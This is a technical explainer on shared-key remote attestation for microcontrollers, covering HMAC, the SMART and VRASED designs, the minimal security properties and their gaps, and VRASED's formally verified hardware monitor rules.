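# Remote attestation with a shared secret key: SMART, VRASED and their limits on AI accelerators

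## Remote attestation with a shared key

Remote attestation is a procedure in which one machine, the verifier, queries another machine, the prover, over a network and judges from the answer what software the prover is running. The procedure has to work above all when the prover already has malware on it.

Makers of cheap connected devices seldom put security first because of cost, size and power constraints. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) argues that detecting an infection is then the next best thing to preventing it, since once the verifier knows, someone can reset the device or roll back its software. The paper's design, VRASED, came with a machine-checked proof. It built on SMART, a 2012 design that first showed how little extra hardware remote attestation needs. Both run on microcontrollers, which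 put a processor, its memory and its peripherals on one small chip. Microcontrollers are very different from the accelerators that train and serve AI models, but the reasoning and its assumptions are easiest to follow on the smaller device.

### The exchange

The protocol has four steps.

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a fresh random value.
2. The prover computes a checksum over its own memory and the challenge.
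3. The prover sends the result back.
4. The verifier checks whether the result matches a memory state that it regards as valid.

Step 4 requires the verifier to know in advance what an honest device holds. These expected contents, or hashes of them, are called reference values. For a meter that runs one firmware image from its manufacturer, the reference value is that image. Reference values for working memory are harder to specify because its contents change as the program runs.

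The challenge ensures that the device's answer is fresh. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes an attack that would be possible without one. An attacker could send a request to the device while it is still clean, keep the answer, infect the device, and forward the old answer whenever the verifier asks. Mixing an unpredictable challenge into the checksum makes the stored answer useless.

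A more exact version comes from Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation*, who define an attestation protocol as three algorithms:

- Setup(1^κ) produces a long-term key *k*, where κ is a security parameter that governs its strength.
- Attest(*k*, *s*) turns the key and the device's state *s* into a token α. The state has two parts, the verifier's challenge and the device's own contents.
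- Verify(*k*, *s*, α) outputs 1 exactly when Attest(*k*, *s*) = α, and 0 otherwise.

The protocol is secure if a compromised prover has only a negligible chance of producing the token for the expected state, even after seeing correct tokens for many other states of its choosing. In Verify, the verifier repeats the prover's computation on the reference values with the same key and compares the result with the prover's token.

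### Why the checksum needs a key

The obvious checksum is a cryptographic hash, a function such as SHA-256 that condenses any amount of data into a short fixed-length value, with no feasible way to find two inputs that give the same value. A hash exposes any change to the memory, but only if the device hashes its real memory contents. Malware can hash a copy of the clean firmware instead and return the correct answer, because the algorithm is public, the challenge arrives in the clear, and the attacker can obtain the firmware. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues rule out the plain hash for this reason in *SMART*.

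Their remedy is a message authentication code, or MAC: a short tag that only a holder of a secret key can compute or check. The usual construction for attestation is HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, built from an ordinary hash function H:

HMAC(K, text) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text ) )

Here ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or and ‖ joins two strings. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated to fill one block of the hash function (64 bytes for SHA-1), and HMAC pads the key with zeros to the same length. The inner hash takes the key and the message, and the outer hash takes the key and the inner result. With the key "Jefe" and the message "what do ya want for nothing?", HMAC over the old MD5 hash gives the tag 750c783e6ab0b503eaa86e310a5db738.

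In attestation, the message is the memory. SMART feeds the challenge into the HMAC along with the memory. VRASED first derives a one-time key from the shared key and the challenge, then uses that key for the HMAC.

Breaking HMAC mathematically is impractical. The strongest attack that Krawczyk and colleagues knew of required correct tags on about 2^64 messages under a single key, which for MD5 they put at 250,000 years of traffic on a one-gigabit link. Malware on the prover can attack much more easily by reading the key or a value that reveals it. Francillon and colleagues point out that if K ⊕ ipad stays in memory after the computation, the attacker can recover K immediately, since ipad is a public constant. The security of the exchange therefore depends on whether the prover can use a key that its own software cannot read, in whole or in part.

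### A small exchange by hand

A toy example shows the dependence on the key. The toy hash starts at 0. For each number it takes in, it adds the number to its current value, squares the sum and keeps the last two digits. The prover's memory has four cells, which hold 12, 7, 30 and 5 on an honest device. The shared key is 23. The toy MAC hashes the key, then the challenge, then the memory.

The verifier sends the challenge 58, and the honest device computes:

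| Number taken in | 23 (key) | 58 (challenge) | 12 | 7 | 30 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running result | 29 | 69 | 61 | 24 | 16 | 41 |

It answers 41. The verifier does the same sum on its reference values, also gets 41, and accepts.

Now malware changes the third cell from 30 to 47. If the attestation code runs over the modified memory, the answer is 16 and the verifier rejects it. The malware has saved a copy of the original 30, so it tries to compute the answer from the clean values, but it has to guess the key. A guess of 24 gives 96, which is wrong. Replaying the old answer of 41 also fails, because the verifier's next challenge is 20 and the correct answer to it is 81.

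The defence fails without a key. For the challenge 58, the unkeyed toy hash of the clean memory is 56, and the malware can compute that as easily as the honest device can. The defence also fails if the malware can read the key, because it can then do the calculation in the table and send 41, and the verifier will accept an infected device.

The toy scheme has two flaws that HMAC repairs. First, its numbers are so short that an attacker could test all hundred keys against one recorded answer, whereas VRASED's tags are 256 bits long. Second, its tag is the running result itself, so anyone who sees 41 can continue the calculation and get a valid tag for a memory with a fifth cell, without knowing the key. Plain SHA-256 with the key placed in front has the same weakness, which HMAC's outer hash removes.

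### The device

The standard test device in this literature is the MSP430, a Texas Instruments microcontroller family used in utility meters, cars and consumer goods. It has one processor core and 16-bit addresses, so program, data and peripheral registers must all fit in 64 KB. The working memory is typically 4 to 16 KB, and the clock usually runs at 8 to 25 MHz. Some later models, including the MSP430X, extend the design. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider class of devices as single-core chips of 8 to 32 bits with up to 128 KB of addressable memory.

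These chips have no memory management unit, the circuit that on a laptop gives each program its own view of memory and stops it from accessing other programs' memory. Many also lack the simpler memory protection unit. Programs usually run without an operating system, and any instruction can read any address, so malware on the device can read a key in ordinary memory with a single load instruction. Read-only memory alone does not keep the key secret, because it stops software from changing the key but not from reading it.

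### Why not public-key signatures

A phone or a server would sign its answer with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, so the verifier would have no secret to protect. With a shared key, the verifier can compute any answer that the prover can. El Defrawy and colleagues note that public-key cryptography could improve key management, but they left it out to keep the design minimal. With signatures, they would still have had to solve the hard part, which is keeping malware from reading the key.

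De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues make the argument from speed in the VRASED paper. They use Curve25519 as a benchmark, an elliptic curve that lets two parties agree on a shared secret by exchanging public values. Their figure of about 9 million clock cycles for one run comes from Hinterwälder, Moradi and colleagues (2014), who timed the central operation, a scalar multiplication on the curve, in *Full-Size High-Security ECC Implementation on MSP430 Microcontrollers*. Düll, Haase and colleagues (2015) made this operation somewhat faster in *High-speed Curve25519 on 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers*. The curve timings below are for chips with a 16-bit hardware multiplier; a 32-bit one cuts them by roughly a third.

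| Operation | Million cycles | Seconds at 8 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| VRASED, measuring 4 KB | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| SMART, measuring 4 KB | 9.2 | 1.15 |
| One Curve25519 multiplication, Hinterwälder and colleagues | 9.1 | 1.14 |
| One Curve25519 multiplication, Düll and colleagues | 7.9 | 0.99 |

The comparison's last row understates the computation needed for a full key exchange. Düll and colleagues note that an exchange with a new key pair takes two multiplications, which brings the total to nearly 16 million cycles. A key exchange also doesn't measure the device's memory. A device that signs its answer still has to hash its memory first, so the signature adds to that computation.

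But speed is a weaker argument than the headline ratio makes it seem. SMART takes as long to measure 4 KB as the elliptic-curve operation that such designs avoid. Measurement time also grows in proportion to memory size, at roughly 880 cycles per byte for VRASED. At that rate, measuring about 10 KB takes as long as the 2014 multiplication. Measuring a full 64 KB would take some 58 million cycles, or over seven seconds, and one multiplication would add about a sixth to that. However, public-key code was slower in 2012, when SMART's designers made their choice. Hinterwälder and colleagues cite a 2011 implementation, on a different curve, that needed 23.9 million cycles.

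Code size is probably the better argument for a shared key. The two Curve25519 programs take up between 9 and 13 KB, depending on the multiplier, whereas VRASED's entire attestation code fits in 4.5 KB of read-only memory. SMART increased the area of its two test chips by about 10%, mostly to fit the read-only memory for the attestation code. Arm's *Attestation TF M tech forum* (2020) also rates the flash memory requirement as high for elliptic-curve signatures and low for HMAC.

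### Three ways to stop a forged answer

Timing-based software attestation uses no secret. In Pioneer, a system from 2005, the prover runs a checksum routine designed to be as fast as the hardware allows. Malware that substitutes clean values has to execute extra instructions, and the verifier detects the delay. This is the only option for devices already in the field without security hardware, but it works only under strict conditions. Asokan and Paverd list them in *Remote Attestation*: the verifier must know the exact hardware, the routine must be the fastest possible, and the prover must be one network hop away, since variable network delays would hide the delay caused by malware. The hardest condition to guarantee is adversarial silence, meaning that nobody helps the prover during the check. Over the internet, an infected device can pass the challenge to a faster computer and return the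 right answer in time.

Dedicated security hardware removes the need for timing. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate chip that records hashes of the software as it loads and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. Some larger processors instead have built-in protected modes, such as Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone. These options are practical only in devices expensive enough to absorb the cost, and El Defrawy and colleagues estimate that a TPM costs nearly as much as a low-end microcontroller. The basic TPM scheme also records software only as it loads, so malware that takes over later does not appear in the record.

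Hybrid attestation, which includes SMART and VRASED, computes the HMAC in ordinary software and adds just enough hardware to protect the key. It works across any number of network hops, and an accomplice cannot help the attacker because the accomplice does not have the key either. However, the manufacturer must alter the chip, which rules out devices already sold, and someone must install the shared key beforehand. The designs also assume that the attacker uses only software and never opens the package, disturbs the power supply or measures the chip's power draw.

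Francillon and colleagues looked for the smallest set of features that would suffice for remote attestation. They concluded that a low-end processor cannot restrict the key to the attestation code without some hardware support. The minimum they identified is a small circuit that monitors which instruction is executing and which address it accesses, and lets only the attestation code read the key.

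## SMART: keeping the key from the device's own software

SMART adds such a circuit to a microcontroller, along with a small fixed program that uses the key. El Defrawy and colleagues presented it in 2012, and their paper won a Test of Time award in 2024. They wanted a correct answer to show the verifier that it came from the right device and that a chosen region of memory held the expected contents. If the verifier asks, the answer should also show that the device went on to run the code in that region.

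El Defrawy and colleagues assume that malware can fully control the device's software before and after a run. It can read or change any memory that the hardware does not protect, tamper with network traffic and get help from other machines, but it cannot alter read-only memory (ROM). They also assume that the device can switch off direct memory access (DMA) during the run. DMA lets a peripheral read or write memory without going through the processor.

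### One run, step by step

A request contains five values: the challenge *n*, the start and end addresses *a* and *b* of the region to measure, an address *x*, and a flag that tells the device whether to jump to *x* afterwards. The device's ordinary application receives the request and calls the attestation code, which sits in ROM. The attestation code then does the following:

1. It turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current program and run a short routine called a handler.
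2. It loads the key K and starts an HMAC.
3. It feeds in *a*, *b*, *x*, the flag and *n*, together with an optional input for the code at *x* and the address where the tag will go.
4. It feeds in every memory cell from *a* to *b*.
5. It writes the finished tag to the output address, in ordinary memory.
6. It erases its temporary variables.
7. If the flag is on, it jumps to *x* with interrupts still off. If not, it restores the earlier interrupt setting and returns to the application.

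The application sends the tag to the verifier, which computes its own tag using the parameters it asked for.

Step 3 is there because the application may be infected. Malware could pass the attestation code a different pair of addresses, so that the code measures only clean memory. The resulting tag would then cover the wrong addresses and would not match the verifier's. Malware could also withhold the tag, but then the verifier would have no reason to trust the device.

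The jump in step 7 lets the verifier learn that particular code ran. The verifier sets *x* equal to *a*, so that execution starts at the beginning of the region the device has just measured. Interrupts have to stay off here, because otherwise malware could set a timer to go off during the first few instructions at *x*, and the timer's handler could change the code between the check and the execution.

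Malware on an electricity meter, for example, might report false consumption. To rule that out, the verifier has the meter's attestation code compute a tag over a short reading routine and then jump to it. The routine reads the meter's register and calls the attestation code again to compute a second tag over the reading and the first tag. The first tag shows which code took the reading, and the second shows that the reading has not changed since. El Defrawy and colleagues use the same method to prove that a device has wiped itself. In that case, the routine erases all memory except the tag and restarts the chip.

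### The hardware rules

The guard monitors the program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, and the address the instruction would read. It enforces three rules.

- An instruction can read the key only while the program counter is inside the attestation ROM.
- The program counter can enter the ROM only at its first instruction.
- The program counter can leave the ROM only from its last instruction.

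Any violation resets the chip immediately, and the hardware then erases all data memory and registers.

The first rule would not protect the key without the other two, because malware that cannot place its own code in the ROM could still reuse the code already there. In return-oriented programming, an attacker plants false return addresses on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their local variables and the address to go back to. Each function then returns to a fragment of existing code chosen by the attacker, and a chain of such fragments can do almost anything. A ROM fragment that copies part of the key into a register would be very useful to malware. The entry rule stops malware from jumping to that fragment, and the exit rule stops it from interrupting a legitimate run while the registers still hold values computed from the key.

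If the reset or a power cut stops the attestation code before its erasure step, malware could search the leftover data for the key after the restart. Attackers had already recovered keys from microcontrollers this way, so SMART's hardware erases memory at every boot.

Malware can still call the attestation code properly, at its first instruction, with inputs chosen to make it misbehave. No hardware rule prevents this, so the code itself has to be sound. It is 487 lines of C, short enough to inspect by hand, and El Defrawy and colleagues also ran two tools on it. CQUAL marks the key as secret and identifies every variable computed from it. The code then sets each of those variables to zero at the end of its function. Deputy adds bounds checks to memory accesses, and a failed check triggers a reset.

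Malware that calls the attestation code controls both the stack pointer and the output address. If the output address lay inside the attestation code's stack, writing the tag would overwrite the code's working data and might let malware skip instructions or recover bits of the key. The code therefore checks both pointers before it does anything else. Timing is less of a worry because these chips have no caches and the HMAC code has no conditional branches, so it takes the same time whatever the key is.

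SMART's security argument is informal. El Defrawy and colleagues list eleven assertions and reason from them to the three guarantees. Some assertions describe the hardware rules, which the team tested in simulation. Others are assumptions, such as that nobody can forge an HMAC and that nobody attacks the chip physically. The tests can show that the guard catches the violations the team tried, but they cannot rule out that some untested sequence of instructions gets past it. The paper left formal verification to future work.

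### What it costs

El Defrawy and colleagues added SMART to open-source versions of two chips, the MSP430 and Atmel's 8-bit AVR microcontroller. The table below gives chip area in gate equivalents, a standard unit equal to the area of a simple logic gate.

| | AVR | MSP430 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of hardware code changed | 151 of 3,932 | 182 of 4,593 |
| Chip area before (thousand gate equivalents) | 103 | 128 |
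| Chip area after | 113 | 141 |
| Area of the attestation ROM alone | 10.3 | 12.7 |

The changes came to under 200 lines on each chip, and moving the design from the AVR to the MSP430 took one developer a week. Area is a better measure than line count, because one line of hardware code may add a single wire or a whole block of memory. The guard is tiny, and the ROM accounts for nearly all of the 10% increase in area.

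These areas are estimates from design software for a 180-nanometre manufacturing process, since nobody had made the chip. *Reimplementing SMART* (Capella, 2018) describes a later version built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. This version computes the hash in hardware and has a simpler guard than the original. The guard added 8 registers to 2,694 and 54 logic tables to 4,710, so the low estimate for the guard looks right.

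SMART's larger drawback is the time it takes. At 8 MHz, El Defrawy and colleagues measured 48 ms for 32 bytes, 160 ms for 512 bytes and 287 ms for 1 KB. The cycle counts fit a fixed overhead of about 260,000 cycles plus about 128,000 for each 64-byte block. At that rate, measuring the 32 KB of program memory on the test chips would take more than eight seconds, during which the device could not respond to interrupts. This hardly matters for a sensor that reports once an hour, but it would be unacceptable for a pacemaker or a motor controller. The designers concede that SMART may be too slow for some applications and suggest a hardware hash unit as the remedy.

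### The forgery game

SMART presented a design and argued that it was secure. Two years later, Francillon and colleagues, a group that included two of SMART's authors, instead started from a definition of secure attestation and asked what a device needs to meet it.

A game between verifier and prover makes that definition exact. Write *c* for the verifier's challenge and *m* for the memory content that the verifier expects, so that the expected state is (*c*, *m*). The game goes as follows:

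1. The verifier runs Setup(1^κ) to get the key *k*, and gives the prover *c*.
2. The prover submits up to *q* states of its choice, one after another, and gets the correct token for each. It may submit any state except (*c*, *m*).
3. The prover outputs a token α. It wins if Verify(*k*, (*c*, *m*), α) = 1.

The protocol is secure if, for every prover that runs in polynomial time,

Pr[prover wins] ≤ negl(κ),

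where negl is a function that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in κ. Making the key and tag somewhat longer therefore makes forgery enormously harder.

Step 2 matches what malware on a SMART device can do. Malware can call the attestation code any number of times, with any challenge and over any memory contents it sets up. Security requires only that malware cannot produce the token for a clean memory and the current challenge while the device is infected.

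This game closely resembles the standard one for MACs. Both treat the input as a single fixed value, in this case the state passed to Attest, but a real device reads its memory cell by cell over hundreds of milliseconds, and the contents can change in the meantime. Francillon and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to cheat. Malware can compute the right token itself, or it can get the attestation code to return a token that does not match what is in memory.

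### Five properties and the attacks they block

From these two kinds of cheating, Francillon and colleagues derive five properties that the attestation code must have.

Exclusive access means that only the attestation code can read the key. Without this, malware can forge tokens, as in the toy example.

No leaks means that the attestation code reveals nothing that depends on the key, apart from the token. More exactly, once the code has finished, everything else on the device must be statistically independent of the key. If the code left K ⊕ ipad in memory, it would break this property without breaking exclusive access.

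The third property is the immutability of the attestation code. If malware can rewrite this code, it can make it copy the key to ordinary memory. ROM prevents this only when the processor runs the code directly from ROM. Many larger systems first copy code into faster memory, and malware may be able to change the copy before it runs.

Uninterruptibility stops malware from moving, during attestation, into memory that the attestation code has already read. In the toy device, the honest contents are 12, 7, 30 and 5, and malware has changed the third cell to 47. The attestation code reads the key, the challenge 58 and the first two cells, and its running result is 24. An interrupt then gives control to the malware, which writes its 47 into the first cell and restores 30 to the third. The code resumes, reads 30 and 5, and returns 41. The verifier accepts this result, although the malware is still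 on the device.

Reading the cells in an unpredictable order does not help, because malware can interrupt each time the code has worked out which cell comes next, and move only if it occupies that cell. A MAC in its usual role does not have this problem. In the toy case, the tag is genuine and comes from the right device, but it no longer describes the memory.

Controlled invocation, the last of the five, means the attestation code can start only at its intended entry point. If malware could jump in just after the instruction that turns off interrupts, the rest of the run could be interrupted and the moving attack would work again.

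This property is necessary even if the first instruction loads the key, which would leave anyone who skips that instruction without a key. Francillon and colleagues give two reasons. On processors with variable-length instructions, such as Intel's x86, a jump into the middle of an instruction makes the processor read a different instruction from the one the programmer wrote. Malware could also jump to the start of an inner function with a prepared stack, so that the function returns to any other point in the attestation code, including the part that loads the key.

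To provide these properties on a cheap chip, Francillon and colleagues propose nearly the same parts that SMART uses: ROM, a circuit that guards the key, a circuit that checks entry, reliable erasure, a secure reset, and instructions to turn interrupts on and off. They do not include a circuit to check where the program counter leaves the ROM, and they require that the instruction that turns interrupts off cannot itself be interrupted. Both details matter to the dispute about SMART described below.

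### Are the five necessary and sufficient?

Francillon and colleagues claim that dropping any one of the five makes attestation insecure, and that a correctly implemented protocol with all five is secure under the game's definition.

The argument that all five properties are necessary is good, because removing any one of them allows a specific attack. The reasoning does not depend on the kind of device, so a dedicated security chip would also need all five, as would a prover that signs its answer with a private key.

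The attacks show that some defence is necessary, but not that it has to be uninterruptibility. The moving attack exploits memory that changes during the measurement. Eldefrawy and Tsudik (2019), in *Advancing Remote Attestation via Computer-aided Formal Verification of Designs*, treat temporal consistency as a requirement in its own right, meaning that the input must stay the same until the computation has finished. A chip that locked the measured region against writing, and hid the attestation code's working memory from interrupt handlers, could in principle allow interrupts and still return an accurate token. On a chip without memory protection, uninterruptibility is probably the option that needs the least extra hardware.

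Francillon and colleagues call their list of hardware parts necessary and sufficient as well, but later in the paper they claim minimality only for the properties. The slides for their 2014 talk repeat the restriction.

Sufficiency is much weaker, because a good deal of the work happens in the assumptions.

Attestation also requires a MAC that is hard to forge, which the five properties do not guarantee. A device could have all five and still use the toy hash, whose key malware can find by guessing.

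Francillon and colleagues also assume that the attestation code has no bugs or timing leaks. This is a strong assumption for a program that takes its inputs from malware, and it takes for granted exactly what SMART's designers needed CQUAL, Deputy and the pointer checks to achieve. In a footnote to an earlier draft, Francillon and colleagues make the assumption more explicit by including control-flow integrity, meaning that a program follows only the paths its programmer intended, in the code's correctness. Controlled invocation fixes only where the code starts, so the path it takes afterwards depends on the code being correct.

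A more concrete gap is that the five properties include no assumption about DMA, while SMART has an explicit one. The adversary in the 2014 model controls the code on the processor, and the model has a single thread of execution. On a chip with DMA, malware could program a peripheral before the attestation run to move data during it. Memory would then change even though the attestation code ran without interruption. All five properties would hold, and the verifier would accept an infected device.

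Resets cause a smaller problem. As worded, the "no leaks" property covers only the state of the device after the attestation code has finished, so it does not cover a run ended by a power cut. Francillon and colleagues do require erasure after a reset, but as a hardware feature. VRASED later made secure reset and functional correctness separate properties, which brought its list to seven.

The model also excludes physical attacks and assumes an honest verifier. Within these limits, the five properties are a good checklist for a simple single-core chip, but the paper does not prove that they imply security in the game. Tsudik, who co-wrote it, seems to agree, since five years later he and Eldefrawy described the collection of components as "allegedly minimal" and listed a proof of completeness and minimality among the open problems.

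### The endless loop and the disputed interrupt flaw

In the conclusion of their 2014 paper, Francillon and colleagues mention "surprising vulnerabilities" in SMART and refer to a longer version, *Systematic Treatment of Remote Attestation* (Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012). Capella describes two flaws reported in that version.

Nobody disputes the first flaw. The attestation code jumps to *x* without checking what *x* is. If *x* is the entry point of the attestation code itself, the device repeats the measurement endlessly with interrupts off and never returns to its normal work, although the key stays safe. An attacker can cause this without malware on the device by changing *x* in a request as it crosses the network. A single check that *x* lies outside the ROM fixes the flaw, and the 2014 paper includes it. Eldefrawy and Tsudik point out that formal verification would have caught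 the mistake, since no one could have proved that the code always terminates.

The second flaw concerns interrupts, and accounts of it conflict. According to Capella, SMART's designers regarded turning off interrupts as optional, so the key could leak, depending on the interrupt handler. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write in the VRASED paper that SMART did rely on turning off interrupts, but wrongly treated this as instantaneous. On some microcontrollers the instruction takes several clock cycles, and they say an interrupt that arrives in that window could expose the key. They make the point in one sentence, without a worked attack, but it carries some weight because two of them, Eldefrawy and Tsudik, also designed SMART. Writing as a pair in 2019, those two described the delay more mildly, as a subtle issue that makes some proofs fail.

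In footnote 8 of the SMART paper, El Defrawy and colleagues call turning off interrupts redundant for security, given the entry and exit rules. They turn interrupts off for reliability, because an interrupt that arrived during a run would otherwise reset the device.

The footnote is right about ordinary interrupts. If one arrives while the attestation code is running, the program counter moves to the handler, which is outside the ROM. The previous instruction was not the last one in the ROM, so the exit rule resets the chip and the hardware erases memory. If the instruction that turns off interrupts is slow to take effect, an interrupt can cause an unwanted reset, but the key stays secret. The code also turns off interrupts before it loads the key, so in the first few cycles working memory holds no copy of the key for a handler to find.

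The VRASED paper's reading may come from other things that SMART's designers wrote. In their threat model, the attacker cannot interrupt the code in ROM. The slides from El Defrawy and colleagues' 2012 talk list interrupts that run while a copy of the key is in memory as a problem, and give turning interrupts off "immediately" as a countermeasure. Anyone relying on these sources would conclude that security depended on the instruction that turns interrupts off.

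If a design has no rule against leaving the ROM early, protecting the key depends on blocking interrupts. With the parts that Francillon and colleagues list, a handler outside the ROM could run in the middle of a measurement and read the working memory, and the chip would reset only when the handler tried to return. They therefore require an instruction that nothing can interrupt. Capella's guard is similar in that it resets the chip when code that did not enter at the first instruction touches the key, but not when code leaves the ROM early.

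But the footnote is slightly too strong, even for SMART. One exception is the optional jump to *x*. The exit rule no longer protects the device once the program counter leaves the ROM, so the code at *x* needs interrupts off.

The other exception is more serious. The entry and exit rules apply only when the program counter crosses the boundary of the ROM, and an interrupt need not cross it. On many chips, software can set the addresses of interrupt handlers, so malware could set one to a point inside the attestation ROM, just after the erasure step. If interrupts were on, an interrupt during the run would then move the program counter from one ROM address to another, which neither rule forbids as written. The code would continue to its last instruction and exit as the rules allow, with key material still in memory. This case would fit Capella's remark that the leak depends on the handler.

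Malware could use the same trick before the slow instruction has turned interrupts off. An interrupt at that point could send the processor anywhere in the ROM, including to code that reads the key, bypassing the entry rule. Whether this works depends on how the chip's processor handles interrupts. If the program counter passes through an address outside the ROM on the way to the handler, the exit rule still catches it.

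Under the published design, the claim that SMART exposed its key by treating the instruction as instantaneous may hold for interrupt handlers inside the ROM, but it fails for handlers outside it, which is the normal case. VRASED removes this doubt with an additional rule that resets the chip if an interrupt signal arrives at any time while the program counter is in the attestation ROM, wherever the handler is.

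## VRASED: what was proved and how

SMART's designers inspected their attestation code by hand and tested the guard in simulation. *VRASED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) also divides attestation between a fixed program and a small circuit, but designs both so that software tools can check them. Its proof covers any program that malware could run, as long as the chip and the compiler behave as the proof assumes.

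The proof also allows for a stronger attacker. SMART assumes that the device can switch off DMA during a run, whereas VRASED allows malware to control DMA completely. Physical attacks remain outside the threat model.

### The attestation code

The attestation code is a short C function that copies a 64-byte key K from ROM and calls HMAC twice. The first call derives a one-time key from K and the challenge, Chal. The second call uses that one-time key to compute the tag over M, the contents of the attested memory:

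KDF(K, Chal) = HMAC(K, Chal)

tag = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M)

Before calling VRASED's attestation code, the application writes the 32-byte challenge to a fixed address, and the code later overwrites it with the 32-byte tag. Since callers can't choose the output address, VRASED doesn't need the check that SMART's code made on an address malware could have chosen. An optional version also checks that the request came from the verifier.

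The HMAC function comes from HACL∗, a cryptographic library published in 2017. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *HACL∗*, proved three things about the library's code:

- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes at an invalid address.
- **Functional correctness:** the result matches the published standard on every input.
- **Secret independence:** the branches the code takes and the addresses it accesses do not depend on secrets, which rules out certain timing leaks.

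They wrote the library in F∗, a programming language whose type checker can also check proofs. For each function they wrote a short specification that a reader can compare with the published standard, and then a fast implementation. The type checker, with help from an automatic solver called Z3, confirmed that the two always give the same result. A tool called KreMLin then translated the implementation into C.

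In their 2018 preprint, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also mistakenly say that the cryptographic security of HACL∗'s HMAC was verified. Zinzindohoué and colleagues explicitly left cryptographic security out of their verification. The mistake does not affect VRASED's security proof, which assumes that HMAC is secure.

To save time, HACL∗ does not erase its working memory when it finishes. On a chip without memory protection, malware could search the leftover data for the key, so the hardware has to prevent this.

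### The monitor

VRASED's guard is a circuit that monitors seven signals from the processor:

- PC, the program counter
- irq, which is 1 when an interrupt occurs
- Ren and Wen, which are 1 when the processor reads or writes memory
- Daddr, the address it reads or writes
- DMAen, which is 1 when DMA is active
- DMAaddr, the address that DMA is accessing

The monitor's only output is a one-bit signal called reset. Setting it to 1 restarts the chip before the next instruction. The monitor cannot block a single memory access or repair anything, and it has no way to tell malware from honest software. It only compares addresses with the boundaries of a few fixed regions:

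| Region | Contents |
|---|---|
| CR | The attestation code, in ROM, from address CRmin to CRmax |
| KR | The key, in ROM |
| XS | Working memory reserved for the attestation code |
| MR | The challenge, and later the tag |
| AR | The attested memory |

Resetting the chip is a drastic response, and malware can trigger it at any time. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that malware gains nothing by doing so, because it can already crash and restart an unmodified chip.

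### Seven properties

VRASED has to provide seven properties, the five from 2014 plus P3 and P4.

| Property | Requirement | Provided by |
|---|---|---|
| P1, access control | Only the attestation code can access the key | Monitor |
| P2, no leakage | After a run, no unprotected memory or register holds anything computed from the key, except the tag | Monitor and compiler |
| P3, secure reset | After a reset, software finds the registers empty and cannot read any memory that held key material | Monitor and processor |
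| P4, functional correctness | The code always finishes and returns the right HMAC | HACL∗ |
| P5, immutability | Software cannot change the attestation code | ROM |
| P6, atomicity | Nothing interrupts a run | Monitor |
| P7, controlled invocation | A run starts at the first instruction and continues to the last | Monitor |

P4 requires the attestation code to have no bugs, which was an assumption in the 2014 argument. P7 is stricter than its 2014 counterpart, which fixed only where a run starts.

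### Seven axioms

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume, without verifying it, that the processor follows its specification, and they state the parts they rely on as axioms A1 to A5. Axioms A6 and A7 concern the compiler, which turns the C code into machine instructions.

- **A1:** PC always holds the address of the instruction that is executing.
- **A2:** Whenever the processor reads or writes memory, Daddr holds the address and Ren or Wen is 1.
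- **A3:** Whenever DMA accesses memory, DMAaddr holds the address and DMAen is 1. DMA cannot access memory while DMAen is 0.
- **A4:** A completed reset sets all registers to zero, including PC, before any software runs. Software cannot change the reset routine.
- **A5:** Every interrupt sets irq to 1.
- **A6:** When a function returns, it has cleaned every register it used.
- **A7:** The compiled HMAC computes the same result as the verified C code.

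The first five axioms connect the monitor's signals to events on the chip. For example, if an interrupt could occur without setting irq, even a monitor proved correct would miss it. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that OpenMSP430, the open-source version of the chip that they modified, satisfies A1 to A5, but they do not prove it. Anyone who ports VRASED to another kind of processor must first establish matching axioms for it.

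A6 is a demanding requirement for a compiler because it covers all registers, whereas calling conventions normally require a function to restore only some of them. VRASED includes A7 because nobody had written a verified compiler for the MSP430.

### Rules in temporal logic

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues turned the monitor's share of the properties into ten exact rules. They wrote these in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. Time here is a sequence of clock cycles, and the logic has four operators:

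- X φ means that φ holds in the next cycle.
- F φ means that φ holds in some future cycle.
- G φ means that φ holds in every cycle.
- φ U ψ means that ψ holds in some future cycle and φ holds in every cycle before it.

*An introduction to model checking* uses a lift to illustrate the two main kinds of statement. The lift must never move beyond the legal range of floors, which is a safety property (nothing bad ever happens). It must also eventually serve every request, which is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A liveness property typically has the form G(request → F served).

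The monitor's rules are safety properties. In the three below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "implies" and ∈ means "is in".

**Key access:** G: { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ Ren ∧ (Daddr ∈ KR) → reset }

The chip resets in any cycle in which the processor reads an address in the key region while the current instruction lies outside the attestation code. This is a precise statement of SMART's first hardware rule.

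**Interrupts:** G: { irq ∧ (PC ∈ CR) → reset }

If an interrupt occurs while the attestation code is running, the chip resets, regardless of where the interrupt handler is located. Security therefore no longer depends on the instruction that disables interrupts. VRASED includes a wrapper function that disables them before attestation starts, but only to prevent unwanted resets when legitimate applications use it. The wrapper is ordinary software outside the verified design.

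**DMA:** G: { (PC ∈ CR) ∧ DMAen → reset }

The chip resets if DMA is active at any time during an attestation run. This rule closes the DMA gap in the 2014 list of properties. It is stricter than needed to stop the attack, since it also forbids transfers that touch neither the key nor the attested memory. For example, a device that uses DMA for its radio has to pause those transfers before each run.

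The other seven rules do the following:

- Two fix the entry and exit of the attestation code at its first and last instructions, as in SMART.
- Two concern the reserved working memory. Only the attestation code can use it, and that code can write nowhere else except to MR.
- Two keep DMA away from the key and the reserved memory at all times, including between runs.
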